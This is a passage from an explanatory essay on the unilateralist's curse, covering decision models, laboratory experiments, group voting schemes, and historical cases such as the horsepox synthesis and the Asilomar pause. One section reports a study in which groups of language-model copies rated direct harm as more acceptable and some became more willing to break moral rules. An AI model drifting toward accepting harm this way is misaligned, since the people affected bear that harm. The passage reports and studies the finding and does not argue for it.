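
The scientists escape the part of the curse that grows with the size of the group. The chance that they publish a harmful paper is 43.8 per cent with two scientists and 42.6 per cent with fifteen. As the group grows without limit, the chance approaches 42.3 per cent, compared with 100 per cent under the naive rule.

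But fifteen perfectly rational scientists still make more mistakes than one of them would make alone, and they more often err by publishing than by withholding. They publish about 62 per cent of papers when only half should be published, so the curse remains in a milder form.

When Bostrom and colleagues wrote that the curse "is lifted" for rational actors, they were referring to a situation covered by a theorem of Robert Aumann's. He proved that rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot go on disagreeing once they all know one another's conclusions, know that they all know them, and so on. Such people would share a single estimate, so there would be no outlier to act on a mistake. The essay suggests that Bostrom and colleagues were too generous, but their remark did not concern actors like the fifteen scientists, who don't know one another's conclusions. Bostrom and colleagues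 doubt that the theorem applies to many real disputes either, since people start from different beliefs and often have trouble making their honest estimates known to everyone.

The outcome also depends on how accurate the signals are. In very large groups with a 50 per cent bar, 56 per cent of harmful papers get through in equilibrium if signals are right 60 per cent of the time, and 24 per cent if they are right 90 per cent of the time.

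A higher bar for publishing prevents harm but also blocks many good papers. Suppose a leaked recipe for a weapon would be so bad that each scientist wants to be 70 per cent sure a paper is good before it comes out. With signals that are right 75 per cent of the time, a group of fifteen scientists then publishes a harmful paper in 12 per cent of cases but fails to publish a good one in 67 per cent. If the bar rises above 75 per cent, no scientist's signal is strong enough to meet it, so nobody publishes anything.

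These results look much worse than those for the best common threshold, where twenty actors let a harmful initiative through only 4.4 per cent of the time. The main reason is that the scientists' favourable signals are all equally strong. No scientist can tell whether she has better grounds for publishing than her colleagues, so who acts is left to chance. Actors with a common threshold have estimates of varying strength, and the one with the strongest evidence acts.

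A laboratory game by Lewis and colleagues makes the comparison easy. Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of the game, describes the rules. A reward is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens box A unless at least one member chooses B. Each member privately receives a signal that points to one of the boxes. The signal's strength, between 51 and 100, is the percentage chance that it is right. All strengths are equally likely, so signals are right about 75 per cent of the time, the same as for the scientists.

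For two players, the best bar is a signal strength of two-thirds, or 67, which means a player chooses B only if her signal for B is at least that strong. She stays silent with probability 4/9 if the reward is in B and 8/9 if it is in A, so her silence makes A twice as likely as B. If the other player has a signal for B of strength two-thirds, that signal makes B twice as likely as A, which exactly cancels the evidence from her silence.

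With fifteen players, the best bar rises to about 92. The group then wrongly opens B 10 per cent of the time and wrongly leaves it shut 7 per cent of the time, compared with 43 and 18 per cent for the fifteen scientists. With fifty players, the error rates fall to about 6 and 3 per cent. Rational actors can therefore nearly avoid the curse if some of them are likely to have very strong evidence and can recognise it. It's doubtful that any nation would have and recognise such strong evidence about a first release of aerosols.

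Assuming that one's own choice is decisive does not always settle what to do. The fifteen scientists have equilibria besides the mixed one. If two of them always publish, whatever their signals, then nobody is decisive, and no scientist can improve matters by changing only her own behaviour. Every harmful paper appears, although the scientists could prevent this by changing together. The essay on digital minds adds in a note that the reasoning may need qualifying where several people's actions matter jointly but not individually, and where one person's choice is evidence of what the others will choose. If the two scientists think alike, for instance, one who decides to stay silent has grounds to expect the same of the other.

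In a better equilibrium, the group chooses one scientist in advance to decide, and the rest stay silent. This lowers the average error from 30 per cent to 25. Another scientist with a favourable signal has no reason to break the arrangement, because doing so would change the outcome only if the chosen scientist's signal was unfavourable, and the two signals would then cancel out.

### How people behave in experiments

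The essay on rational unilateralists cites two studies as signs that people already reason in this way. In one, *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey had groups of three or six people act as juries in a laboratory. Each player received a private signal of guilt or innocence that was right 70 per cent of the time. When the verdict had to be unanimous, a player whose signal pointed to innocence should, in theory, still have voted to convict 31 per cent of the time in a group of three and 65 per cent in a group of six. Players did so a little over a third of the time in the small groups and nearly half the time in the large ones.

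So they adjusted in the right direction, but they responded much less to the larger group than they should have. The essay notes that the theory predicted individuals' votes better than whole groups' verdicts.

The other study, by Kenneth Hendricks, Joris Pinkse and Robert Porter (2003), examined companies' bids in federal auctions of offshore oil and gas leases. The essay calls the companies' behaviour impressively rational, which fits the more favourable of the two analyses Thaler cites, in which the companies made money. But oil companies may be poor guides to unilateralist situations, because they bid repeatedly and employ specialists, whereas a government considering whether to release aerosols for the first time has had no such practice.

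Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, found that most people have trouble drawing the right conclusion from an event they have to imagine. Each participant voted with two computers on the colour of a ball, and the majority decided. The computers followed a known rule under which they could disagree with each other only if the ball was one particular colour. Since a participant's vote mattered only when the computers disagreed, she could safely vote for that colour every time and ignore her own information. Between 50 and 80 per cent of participants, depending on the feedback they received, failed to vote in the best way. They did much better when they saw the computers' votes before casting their own, and most could then draw the right conclusion from a disagreement.

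An actor in a unilateralist situation usually has to decide before she knows whether anyone else will act, so she can only suppose that the others have chosen not to. If people reason better from facts than from suppositions, telling a nation that nineteen others have considered releasing the aerosols and decided against it should restrain it more than advising it to suppose so.

Lewis and colleagues tested how people behave in unilateralist situations. One real example behind their work is the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox. A single team synthesised it and published the genome, although other researchers might have refrained for fear of helping someone make a weapon. The eight main experiments found that people were too ready to act on their own information. Lewis and colleagues also ran three supplementary studies with another 847 people. The professionals in the main experiments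 responded only to written scenarios, so their answers may not match their conduct in office.

Baldava's simulation gives a rough idea of where lay players set their bars in the two-box game. The figures in the last two columns come from approximations Baldava fitted to data from Lewis and colleagues, so they are less reliable than results the experimenters reported themselves. The best bars follow from the rules of the game.

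| Players in the group | Best bar | Average bar, prize of 1 cent | Average bar, prize of $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.2 |
| 15 | 91.5 | 76.1 | 80.5 |
| 50 | 96.6 | 77.0 | 81.4 |

In groups of three, the average player was cautious enough, and was too cautious when a dollar was at stake. The best bar rises steeply in larger groups, but players hardly changed theirs. If fifty people all used a bar of 77, they would wrongly open box B about 93 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent with the best bar.

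Players' bars for acting varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 13.5 points. In a unilateralist situation, the most easily convinced member matters most. In a typical group of three playing for one cent, that member would act on a signal of about 64, well below the 74 that the group needs. A group can therefore act too often even when its average member has the right bar.

The size of the prize should not have affected the bar, because it multiplies the gain from being right and the loss from being wrong by the same factor. The players nevertheless became more careful when the prize was larger. This looks like the reluctance to bear sole responsibility that Lewis and colleagues describe, and it would explain why players adjusted their bars more for the stakes than for the number of players. Lewis and colleagues found that this reluctance reduces excessive action when only a few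 people can act and they know the stakes are high. It offers too little protection when many people can act.

Fear of responsibility can also lead people to act. In *Pivotal voting*, Davenport and Winet (2022) ran experiments in which people voted on whether to punish someone. People whose vote could decide the outcome were more likely to vote for punishment, even when they had the same information about how others had voted. They also took a harsher view of what the person deserved. In a separate study with written scenarios, people held a voter who blocked a group's decision more responsible for the outcome than one who went along with it.

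The two findings seem compatible if people dislike being blamed for departing from the group. Going along with the group meant completing a decision that others already supported in the punishment experiments, but it means leaving things as they are in a unilateralist situation. If so, the same motive that restrains someone from launching an initiative alone might also discourage a member from vetoing a bad one that all the others support. Neither person needs to have thought about what it implies that their choice is decisive.

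### Estimating what others' silence means

Bostrom and colleagues conclude that the full calculation will often be infeasible, because it requires an actor to state the value of an initiative as a single number, to know how widely such values and her own errors vary, and to estimate how many others are in the same position. As a cruder alternative, the essay on digital minds suggests that people who cannot consult anyone demand more confidence and a higher estimated value than usual before acting. The essay acknowledges that this gives little guidance on how much more to demand.

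The relevant number of actors is the number who have considered the step, which is often smaller than the number who could take it. An actor's inaction is evidence against an initiative only if that actor has considered and rejected it. Suppose sixteen of the other nineteen nations have never looked into aerosols. Their inaction gives the twentieth nation no evidence, and if the remaining three are as well informed as it is, it should use the threshold for four actors, 1.00, rather than the 1.84 for twenty. The essay on digital minds suggests asking whether others have probably had the same idea and, if so, why none of them has acted on it.

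Some actors who approve of an initiative also do nothing, perhaps because they lack money or are waiting for someone else to pay. A nation that mistook their inaction for disapproval would be too cautious. Correlated errors weaken the evidence further. If the three nations that studied aerosols all used the same climate model, their rejections are weaker evidence than three independent ones, and if the twentieth nation knows of a flaw in that model, they may be very weak evidence.

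## Ways of deciding together

A nation that has to guess why nineteen others have held back could ask them instead. If the twenty can also decide together, one nation's mistake is no longer enough to release the aerosols.

Bostrom and colleagues bring such arrangements, along with the individual threshold, under one proposal, the *principle of conformity*. Under it, an actor working for the common good in a unilateralist situation should reduce the likelihood of undertaking or spoiling the initiative alone "to a level that ex ante would be expected to lift the curse". *Ex ante* means before anyone knows how the initiative will turn out. A policy lifts the curse if, when every actor in such situations follows it, we should expect the curse to cause no excess or shortage of initiatives.

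The excess can be large. Suppose again that the values of proposals follow a standard normal distribution, so that half are worth carrying out, and that five actors have independent standard normal errors. Under the naive rule, they launch five-sixths of all proposals. (They pass up a proposal only if −V* exceeds all five errors. These six numbers follow the same distribution, so each has a one-in-six chance of being the largest.) If all five must agree, they carry out only one-sixth. A policy that lifts the curse brings either figure to about one half. A useful policy must also pick the right proposals, since tossing a coin for each one would also carry out about half.

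### Five actors under different rules

Bostrom and colleagues plot the expected payoff of several rules for five actors. The figures below follow from the same assumptions. The last column gives the average value per proposal when V* varies as above.

| Rule | Harmful initiative (V* = −1) goes ahead | Good initiative (V* = +1) goes ahead | Average value per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 57.8% | 99.99% | 0.21 |
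| One arbitrary member decides | 15.9% | 84.1% | 0.28 |
| Best common threshold (1.13) | 8.0% | 94.9% | 0.33 |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% | 0.35 |
| Pooled estimate | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0.36 |
| Perfect knowledge | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

The common threshold requires no communication, yet it achieves about four-fifths of full pooling's improvement over the naive rule. Bostrom and colleagues describe the single decider as nearly matching the threshold. That seems generous, since the single decider misses a good initiative three times as often as the threshold does.

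Correlated errors reduce the advantage of deciding together. With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the harmful initiative goes ahead 10.6 per cent of the time under a majority vote and 9.8 per cent of the time under a pooled estimate. With a single decider, it still goes ahead 15.9 per cent of the time.

### Pooling evidence

Pooling requires the most communication. Each actor contributes data and reasoning, and the group acts on one joint estimate. In the model, the joint estimate is the plain average, because all five actors are equally accurate. If some actors are more accurate, their estimates should count for more, and the group first has to agree on which actors those are.

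Actors may not know of one another, and sharing all their information takes time and money. Even if they do share it, they may still disagree. Twenty governments could study the same climate data and reach different conclusions about whether cooling the planet justifies reducing rainfall in some regions.

Sometimes actors disagree about whether to release information and cannot consult outsiders without revealing it. The scientists who accidentally made an airborne form of HIV cannot ask an outside virologist whether to publish without telling her that it exists, and she could then publish that herself. Each person they consult becomes another actor, which makes disclosure more likely. The scientists can still compare views among themselves, since they all already know.

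In theory, actors could share their conclusions without the evidence behind them, and Aumann's theorem would then rule out lasting disagreement between rational people with the same starting beliefs. But two governments may start from different beliefs about how far to trust climate models, and whatever stops them from sharing data may also stop each from believing that the other's stated estimates are honest.

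Actors may agree without having pooled their evidence. Suppose two nations each hold one secret measurement, equally likely to be high or low, and the aerosols are safe if the two readings match and unsafe if they differ. Each nation alone puts the chance of safety at 50 per cent. If they exchange only these estimates, they agree but learn nothing, although exchanging the readings would have settled the question.

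### Votes, laws and the tallest member

A majority vote needs only a yes or a no from each member. Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in a unilateralist situation promote a vote among those able to act, accept the result and encourage others to accept it. Under this approach, which they sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought", nobody has to change their mind about the initiative.

In a majority vote, the middle estimate in effect decides. If four nations put V* at −1 and a fifth puts it at +5, the average is +0.2, which favours release, but the nations would vote against it four to one. Voting is therefore safer than averaging when one member may be badly wrong or may exaggerate to get its way. It still requires the actors to find one another and abide by the result.

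A unanimity rule guards even better against harmful steps, but it also lets any one member block a beneficial one. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), language models bargained over changes that needed everyone's consent. In 60 games, they adopted a change that benefited all of them 6 times when they were only reminded of the voting threshold, and 31 times when they could also see the vote counts. The result comes from one game design, but it suggests that some agreements fail because members lack information that would be easy to provide.

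Actors can also defer to existing laws or customs, if everyone doing so would remove the curse. This needs little new communication, and people may accept it readily because they already respect those laws or customs. But the law may give the decision to a biased body, or there may be no law. If twenty nations each pass their own rules on aerosols, the most permissive nation decides for all of them, so governments face the curse instead of scientists.

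Actors who cannot communicate can imagine a vote instead of holding one. Each goes ahead if and only if she predicts that a majority of those able to act would approve. If all the predictions are right, the result is the same as a real vote. But if most of five actors are opposed, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging the majority view, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 per cent. Enthusiasts may misjudge the majority view more often, since people tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions. Bostrom and colleagues think the rule would still help, as long as the keenest actors realise that they are unusually keen.

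The simplest rule leaves the decision to the tallest actor, who goes ahead if she thinks the initiative is worth more than zero, while everyone else refrains. Height has no bearing on judgement, so the rule removes the bias towards action but makes the decision no more accurate than one person's. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people would accept such a rule, and it offers no protection if the tallest actor is careless. Each actor also has to know whether somebody taller could act. If two actors both believe they are the tallest, the chance that an initiative with V* = −1 goes ahead rises from 15.9 to 29.2 per cent.

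### Who gets a vote

Bostrom and colleagues limit the vote to those able to undertake the initiative, partly because these actors are often easy to identify. They also give a case where this limit looks wrong, in which two of the three actors who could take a step favour it, but nearly all of the millions of people it would affect think it harmful. A vote among the three leaves out those who would bear the consequences. It may also leave out people who understand the subject better, so another option is to give a vote to everyone whose judgement meets some standard of competence.

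Actors may be able to act only because they already favoured the initiative. Suppose twenty nations each consider building aircraft to spread aerosols, and only those with a positive estimate build them. If V* = −1, about three will. If those that built them keep the same opinions, they will all vote in favour of using them. The harmful release then goes ahead whenever at least one nation has built the aircraft, which happens 96.8 per cent of the time, the same as under the naive rule. A majority of all twenty would approve it in fewer than one in 10,000 cases.

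Widening the vote can again conflict with secrecy, because members of the public cannot vote on publishing the HIV paper unless they learn what it contains. Bostrom and colleagues suggested in 2013 that the scientists imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew. The imagined voters should decide whether to publish in the actual world, where the information is still secret, because publishing would make little difference in the imagined world, where they already have it.

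A group may also have reason to exclude some of those able to act. Suppose four of five nations promise to abide by a vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will release the aerosols whenever it thinks fit. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that including the fifth nation may be unfair, because it would influence the others without giving up any of its own freedom. Excluding it might also encourage nations to commit to abiding by the vote.

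If one of the five nations refuses to be bound by the vote, and approval takes three votes whether or not that nation takes part, its vote does not affect whether the aerosols are released. When it is in favour, it releases them whatever the result, and when it is against, three of the other four must vote yes. With V* = −1, the release happens 17.0 per cent of the time, compared with 3.1 per cent if all five keep to the result. One nation's refusal therefore makes the harmful release more than five times as likely.

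A group that decides well together may still harm people outside it. The 2013 paper mentions a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom can wreck it by withdrawing. If the bosses believe they are serving the common good and defer to one another, the cartel lasts longer and the rest of society is worse off.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the 1970s, biologists who feared that some experiments with *recombinant DNA* (DNA joined from different sources) might be dangerous agreed to stop them until they could meet. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces the alarm to 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, described her plans at a summer course. She intended to put genes from SV40, a tumour virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who ran the course, feared that the bacteria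 might spread a cancer-causing gene and urged Berg to stop the work. Berg at first saw no real danger, but Mertz gave up the experiment.

Her restraint did not bind anyone else. In 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to clone animal DNA in bacteria. Their success made people more afraid of what such experiments might do and more hopeful of making money from them.

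In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to suspend two types of experiment. *Trust in Science*, a paper on later calls to ban gene editing, describes the first type as making self-copying DNA that carried genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins. The second joined such DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, scientists had attempted nothing similar since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues not to publish atomic data that might help Germany.

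Many scientists protested against the moratorium, but they all observed it, according to the US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It held until February 1975, when about 150 scientists, along with lawyers, officials and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They reached a consensus that the research should resume under strict guidelines, although some prominent participants objected. The National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research in the United States, then issued guidelines, as did similar bodies in other countries.

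The pause shows that scientists can give up acting alone for at least seven months without a law forcing them to. It is much less clear whether the pause prevented any harm. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that researchers have since carried out hundreds of millions of such experiments with no documented danger to public health, and that those who saw no risk now appear to have been right. If so, the pause delayed harmless work, though it may still have been reasonable in 1974, when scientists had little data. Berg also credits the scientists' openness with winning public trust and helping to avoid restrictive national laws.

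Berg doubts that the method would work as well for later disputes over embryonic stem cells or genetically modified crops. The scientists at Asilomar raised the alarm about their own work, and they reached an agreement before entrenched opposition formed. The later disputes involve commercial interests and moral disagreements that discussion may not resolve. He thinks compromise on these may be possible only through politics and majority rule.

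Companies and universities already stood to gain privately in the 1970s, so better shared judgement could not have been enough to restrain them. Yi notes that Stanford filed a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium, and that a team at the University of California, San Francisco later breached the guidelines in the race to clone the insulin gene. Critics also complained that the conference excluded groups whom the technology might affect and treated a broad social question as a technical one. Berg replies that three days left time only for the immediate hazards, and that other questions could wait until they became pressing.

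### The journals' agreement of 2003

In 2003, scientific journals agreed to screen submissions for information especially open to misuse and to seek outside advice before publishing it. Two studies had prompted the agreement, one describing a mousepox virus that overcame genetic resistance in mice and the other the chemical synthesis of poliovirus. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues note that the procedure was used again after two studies showed how to make bird flu spread through the air between ferrets.

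The agreement had no legal force, and Bostrom and colleagues claim only that it may have helped to lift the curse. Its main advantage is that a few advisers can judge a dangerous paper without the public learning what it contains. But by the time an editor sees a paper, the research is complete, and the author can still describe it at a conference or, if the paper is rejected, submit it elsewhere. If each journal decides for itself, the most permissive one determines what gets published, unless they all follow the same advice.

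### Advice for a small field

A field of ten organisations can often coordinate by much simpler means than an international conference. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* recommends first asking other organisations what they think of a plan and why. The essay's ten organisations are each right 90 per cent of the time. Suppose any that favours going ahead asks one other, chosen at random, and gives up if the other disagrees. The chance of a premature political campaign then falls from 65 to about 8 per cent, and a good plan would still almost always find support. If a mistaken organisation instead keeps asking until another agrees, the chance rises to 26 per cent, because any two mistaken organisations will eventually find each other.

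The essay also recommends outside reviewers, who can check the facts behind an evaluation, look for considerations it left out and repeat it with a different method. They can also hold a *pre-mortem*, imagining that the plan has failed and asking why. For some basic questions, the essay mentions consulting a language model that doesn't flatter its user. If all ten organisations consulted the same model, though, their errors would become correlated, because a fault in the model could mislead them all.

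When organisations still disagree, they may be able to bargain. In another example from the essay, one organisation wants to start an AI rights movement and another wants to lobby Congress. Each thinks the other's plan would interfere with its own, and both would prefer patient technical work to running both campaigns at once, so they can agree on the technical work. Organisations can also give up acting alone on one matter in return for a concession on another, which is close to moral trade. Neither has to admit a mistake, so a bargain can succeed where argument has failed. But an organisation that wins concessions by holding back has a reason to threaten to act alone again.

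### Whether discussion makes groups cautious

Several studies have found that people deciding in groups are more willing than people deciding alone to accept harm to a few for the benefit of many. One of them, by Marta Rokosz and colleagues, attributes this to groups giving more weight to consequences. In its account, groups respect moral rules no less than individuals do and are no more inclined to act for the sake of acting.

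*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar shift in language models. Copies of the same model discussed moral dilemmas in pairs or threes for six rounds and rated how acceptable each action was from 1 to 7. When an action involved harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to save five, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as great in groups as for a model alone. Ratings of indirect harm, such as flipping a switch that kills one person, did not change significantly. All six models rated direct harm as more acceptable in groups, although for GPT-4.1 the shift was significant only in threes.

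The reason for the shift is unclear. Keshmirian and colleagues found that some models became more willing to break moral rules in groups. They also report greater impartiality overall, but none of the six models became significantly more impartial when analyzed separately. Since the groups consisted of identical copies, the experiment doesn't show what models with different training would do. The dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the higher ratings don't show that the groups judged less accurately.

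Releasing aerosols might well harm some people to help many more, so discussion could make every nation more willing to go ahead. A vote cannot correct a shift that all the members share. If discussion added 0.5 to the estimates of five nations, the chance that a majority approved a release with V* = −1 would rise from 3.1 to 17.5 per cent. That is still below the 57.8 per cent chance of a release when five nations act separately without discussion. The nations could write down their estimates before they talk, to see later whether new evidence or the discussion itself changed their minds.

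## When acting alone does harm and when it does good

Every remedy for the curse stops someone from acting, so it helps only where people would otherwise act alone too readily. Bostrom and colleagues give several historical cases in which people may have acted too readily. These cases fit the model less well than the example of the twenty nations does, because the people involved did not always want the same thing, and those who did not act had often never considered acting.

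### Rabbits in Australia

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Victoria, imported about two dozen rabbits from England to hunt on his estate. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm and might add a touch of home. Within three years he had thousands. The University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle* reports that they then spread across the continent at about 100 kilometres a year, the fastest rate on record for an introduced mammal. They still cost Australian farmers an estimated $200 million a year.

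Many settlers could have imported rabbits, and nobody has been able to undo the damage. But other settlers shared Austin's optimism. Cooke and Munday, who have traced the history of the invasion, report that the local newspaper praised his shipment and warned him only to keep the hares from becoming a pest. His neighbours valued the rabbits for sport and accepted some as gifts. A vote among landowners would probably have approved the import, because nearly all of them made the same mistake.

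The mistake was understandable, because settlers had brought in rabbits at least ninety times since 1788 without starting an invasion. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) compared the genes of 187 rabbits from several countries. Of the 62 from mainland Australia, 57 belonged to one closely related group spread over thousands of kilometres, which the study traced to Austin's birthplace in England. The earlier arrivals were mostly domestic animals, while Austin's were partly wild and probably better suited to the country. Cooke and Munday caution that large areas were not sampled, and that rabbits from older colonies probably contributed some genes.

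If the study is right, the number of importers mattered for a reason the model leaves out. The result varied from one shipment to the next, as did the estimates. If each shipment had a 1 per cent chance of starting an invasion, ninety shipments would have about a 60 per cent chance of starting at least one, even if every importer had judged the risk correctly.

### Two nuclear secrets

The case of the physicist Joseph Rotblat fits the model more closely. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, so a chain reaction might produce an explosion of unprecedented power. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments, and he vowed to tell no one. Others plausibly kept quiet for the same reason. When war broke out, Rotblat decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided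 in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with starting Britain's bomb project.

He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the bomb. By then he believed that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the weapon offensively. Both errors had made speaking up look better than it was, as the model predicts for whoever breaks a silence. But he had changed his mind about speaking up because war broke out, and the other physicists knew about the war too. He may have been no more optimistic than they were and just acted sooner. If someone else would have spoken up within months, his decision only made it happen earlier.

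Forty years later, staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it. Only four governments were thought to know the mechanism, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff believed that secrecy fuelled the Cold War by leaving nuclear policy to a security elite. They accepted that the article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build the bomb, but judged that the benefit outweighed this risk.

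The four governments had certainly considered the matter, and nobody could take the article back. But their silence was weak evidence that publication would harm the world, because a state with a powerful weapon gains from keeping it secret whether or not publication would do harm. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether either Rotblat or the magazine did more harm than good.

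They also point out that news organisations regularly face smaller choices of this kind, such as whether to name a murder suspect who has not been charged, or whether to report a celebrity's suicide when the coverage may prompt imitation. Only one outlet has to publish for the information to become public. An outlet that holds back may also lose readers to one that publishes, so commercial pressure makes the curse worse.

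### The horsepox virus

Gregory Lewis (2018) asked in *Horsepox synthesis* whether a more recent project was a case of the curse. Ryan Noyce and David Evans, virologists at the University of Alberta, had ordered DNA fragments by mail and assembled them into a working horsepox virus. Horsepox does not make people ill, but critics feared that the published method would help someone recreate its relative, smallpox.

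The Pandora Report (2024) lists the researchers' three reasons: to show that such a synthesis was possible, to develop a virus that attacks cancer cells, and to provide a possible smallpox vaccine. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans concluded that synthetic biology could probably now produce any virus. That finding could support publishing the work to warn governments, or withholding it to avoid encouraging imitators.

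Experts disagreed about both the harm and the benefit. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* found that misuse would require great skill. The team that synthesized horsepox used tools developed for vaccinia, which is more closely related to horsepox than smallpox is, so anyone adapting them to smallpox might have to solve further problems. An experienced group could do so with more time and money. In *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, Koblentz judged the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case even weaker.

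A biotechnology company, Tonix Pharmaceuticals, had paid for the work, so concern for the common good was not the only motive. It is also unclear whether any other laboratory had considered the project and declined. The journals' decisions fit the curse better. Two leading journals rejected the paper before PLOS One published it in January 2018 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2018). But the rejections may have had nothing to do with security, and Tonix had already announced the result in a press release.

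In January 2020 the company announced that, despite public criticism, it had synthesised vaccinia as well. Koblentz (2020), in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, remarked that nobody seemed to notice.

### Ellsberg, Galileo and other dissenters

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Many other people had the clearance to read them. Bostrom and colleagues presume that most of these people thought a leak would not serve the common good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet, which seems wrong.

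Many people could have leaked the Pentagon Papers, and no one could have undone the leak. But Ellsberg's colleagues may not have shared his aim. One commenter on the essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that most of those who stayed silent had taken part in the conduct that the papers exposed. They also had careers to protect. Since they had access to the same documents as Ellsberg, they probably disagreed with him less about the facts than about loyalty and what the public was entitled to know. The curse concerns errors of estimation, and Ellsberg's case may not have involved one.

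The essay names four more people who did good by acting alone. Harriet Tubman led people out of slavery, and Oskar Schindler saved Jews from the Nazis. Both were resisting people with monstrous aims, and deferring to those people would not have corrected any error. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. He had to decide within minutes, and he was not overriding the considered judgement of a group of peers.

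The case of Ignaz Semmelweis is harder to dismiss. He had doctors in his maternity clinic disinfect their hands, although many of his contemporaries rejected the idea. Doctors presumably all wanted their patients to live, and any head of a clinic could have done the same. His case differs from the aerosol example because he could try the method in one place with little risk and stop if it failed.

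In 2013 Bostrom and colleagues also called it embarrassing that their principle could be taken to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the view that the earth goes round the sun. They added in a note that it was unclear whether many others could have done what he did, or whether everyone involved cared only about the common good. In the 2016 version they omit Galileo but still concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed, and that following the principle might not have made history go better.

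### Whether people already hold back enough

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on that concession. It argues that many forces already stop people from acting alone. People conform by reflex, as in Solomon Asch's experiments, where participants gave plainly wrong answers because everybody else in the room had. Loyalty to friends and tribe also holds them back. Societies punish dissenters with anything from withheld funding or promotion to execution. The biggest obstacle is that better ways of doing things are hard to find. A general norm of deference would add another obstacle, so the essay argues that those who urge caution should base their case on the specific harm they fear.

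The model gives an estimate of how much damage such a norm might do. Suppose social pressure has already raised the threshold of each of five actors from 0 to 1.13, the best common threshold for a group of that size, so they need no further correction. If they then read about the curse and raise their thresholds by another 1.13, they miss an initiative worth +1 in 58 per cent of cases, up from 5 per cent. The average value per proposal drops from 0.33 to a little over 0.21, almost exactly what they would get by following the naive rule without social pressure.

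So it matters how strong the existing pressure is. In experiments by Joshua Lewis and colleagues, fear of sole responsibility was usually too weak to offset the curse. This counts only partly against the essay, because the participants didn't risk prison or their careers. The pressure to stay silent was surely much stronger for people in Ellsberg's position.

The essay is less convincing about dangerous technology. It claims that the harms of sharing weapons technology are widely understood and that altruists who act alone are at most a minor factor. But the staff of the *Progressive* understood the harm and still published, apparently out of concern for the public. A reader comments that acting alone may be good "until it suddenly isn't", since new technology lets one person do lasting global harm. Another replies that people in every age could have said the same. Still, a good record is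 only limited evidence of safety. Rabbit imports caused no invasion for seventy years, until the shipment of 1859.

### How well the replies work

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the historical record may be misleading, because people remember the times when acting alone worked out well. Successes may have been rarer than failures but more extreme. This weakens any argument that relies on a list of heroes, but it does not show that the failures did more harm than the successes did good. If nine failures each do 1 unit of harm and one success does 20 units of good, the net benefit is 11 units. People also remember spectacular failures such as Austin's and forget the ninety shipments that came to little. Nobody has a fair sample of unilateral acts that would settle the question.

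Another reply is to widen the imagined electorate. Ellsberg could have imagined a vote that included the American public as well as officials with clearance, and the public might well have favoured disclosure. This reply works in his case because the public had a strong claim to a say in the war. It hardly helps in the cases of Galileo and Semmelweis, because a wider vote might also have rejected their ideas. Letting actors choose the electorate is also dangerous, since someone set on a course of action can usually think of a group that would approve.

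In 2013 Bostrom and colleagues also suggested that past defiance of authority may have turned out well by luck, just as a gambler can bet irrationally and win. They answered the objection that luck runs out over centuries by saying that the many decisions to defy authority may have amounted to a single large bet on science and innovation, which happened to pay off. If so, people today should adopt the principle. But anyone can use luck to explain away any record that counts against their view, and the 2016 version leaves the argument out.

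The best reply is that two biases may have offset each other. If scholars of past ages deferred too much to authority, the curse may have brought them nearer to the right amount of independence. The curse would then be real, but removing only the curse would have done harm. Bostrom and colleagues compared this to putting a new boot on one foot and keeping an old moccasin on the other. The reply is consistent with their model but concedes much of the objection. The case for their principle is then strong only where the pressure to conform is weaker than the curse.

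They think modern science may put too little pressure on researchers to conform, because it awards honours and prizes for originality and for being first. The essay disagrees, noting that dissenters still lose funding and promotion. Both may be right about different decisions. A young researcher who challenges her field's main theory probably faces too much pressure, while one who can publish a striking but dangerous method may face too little.

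### Thinking alone and acting alone

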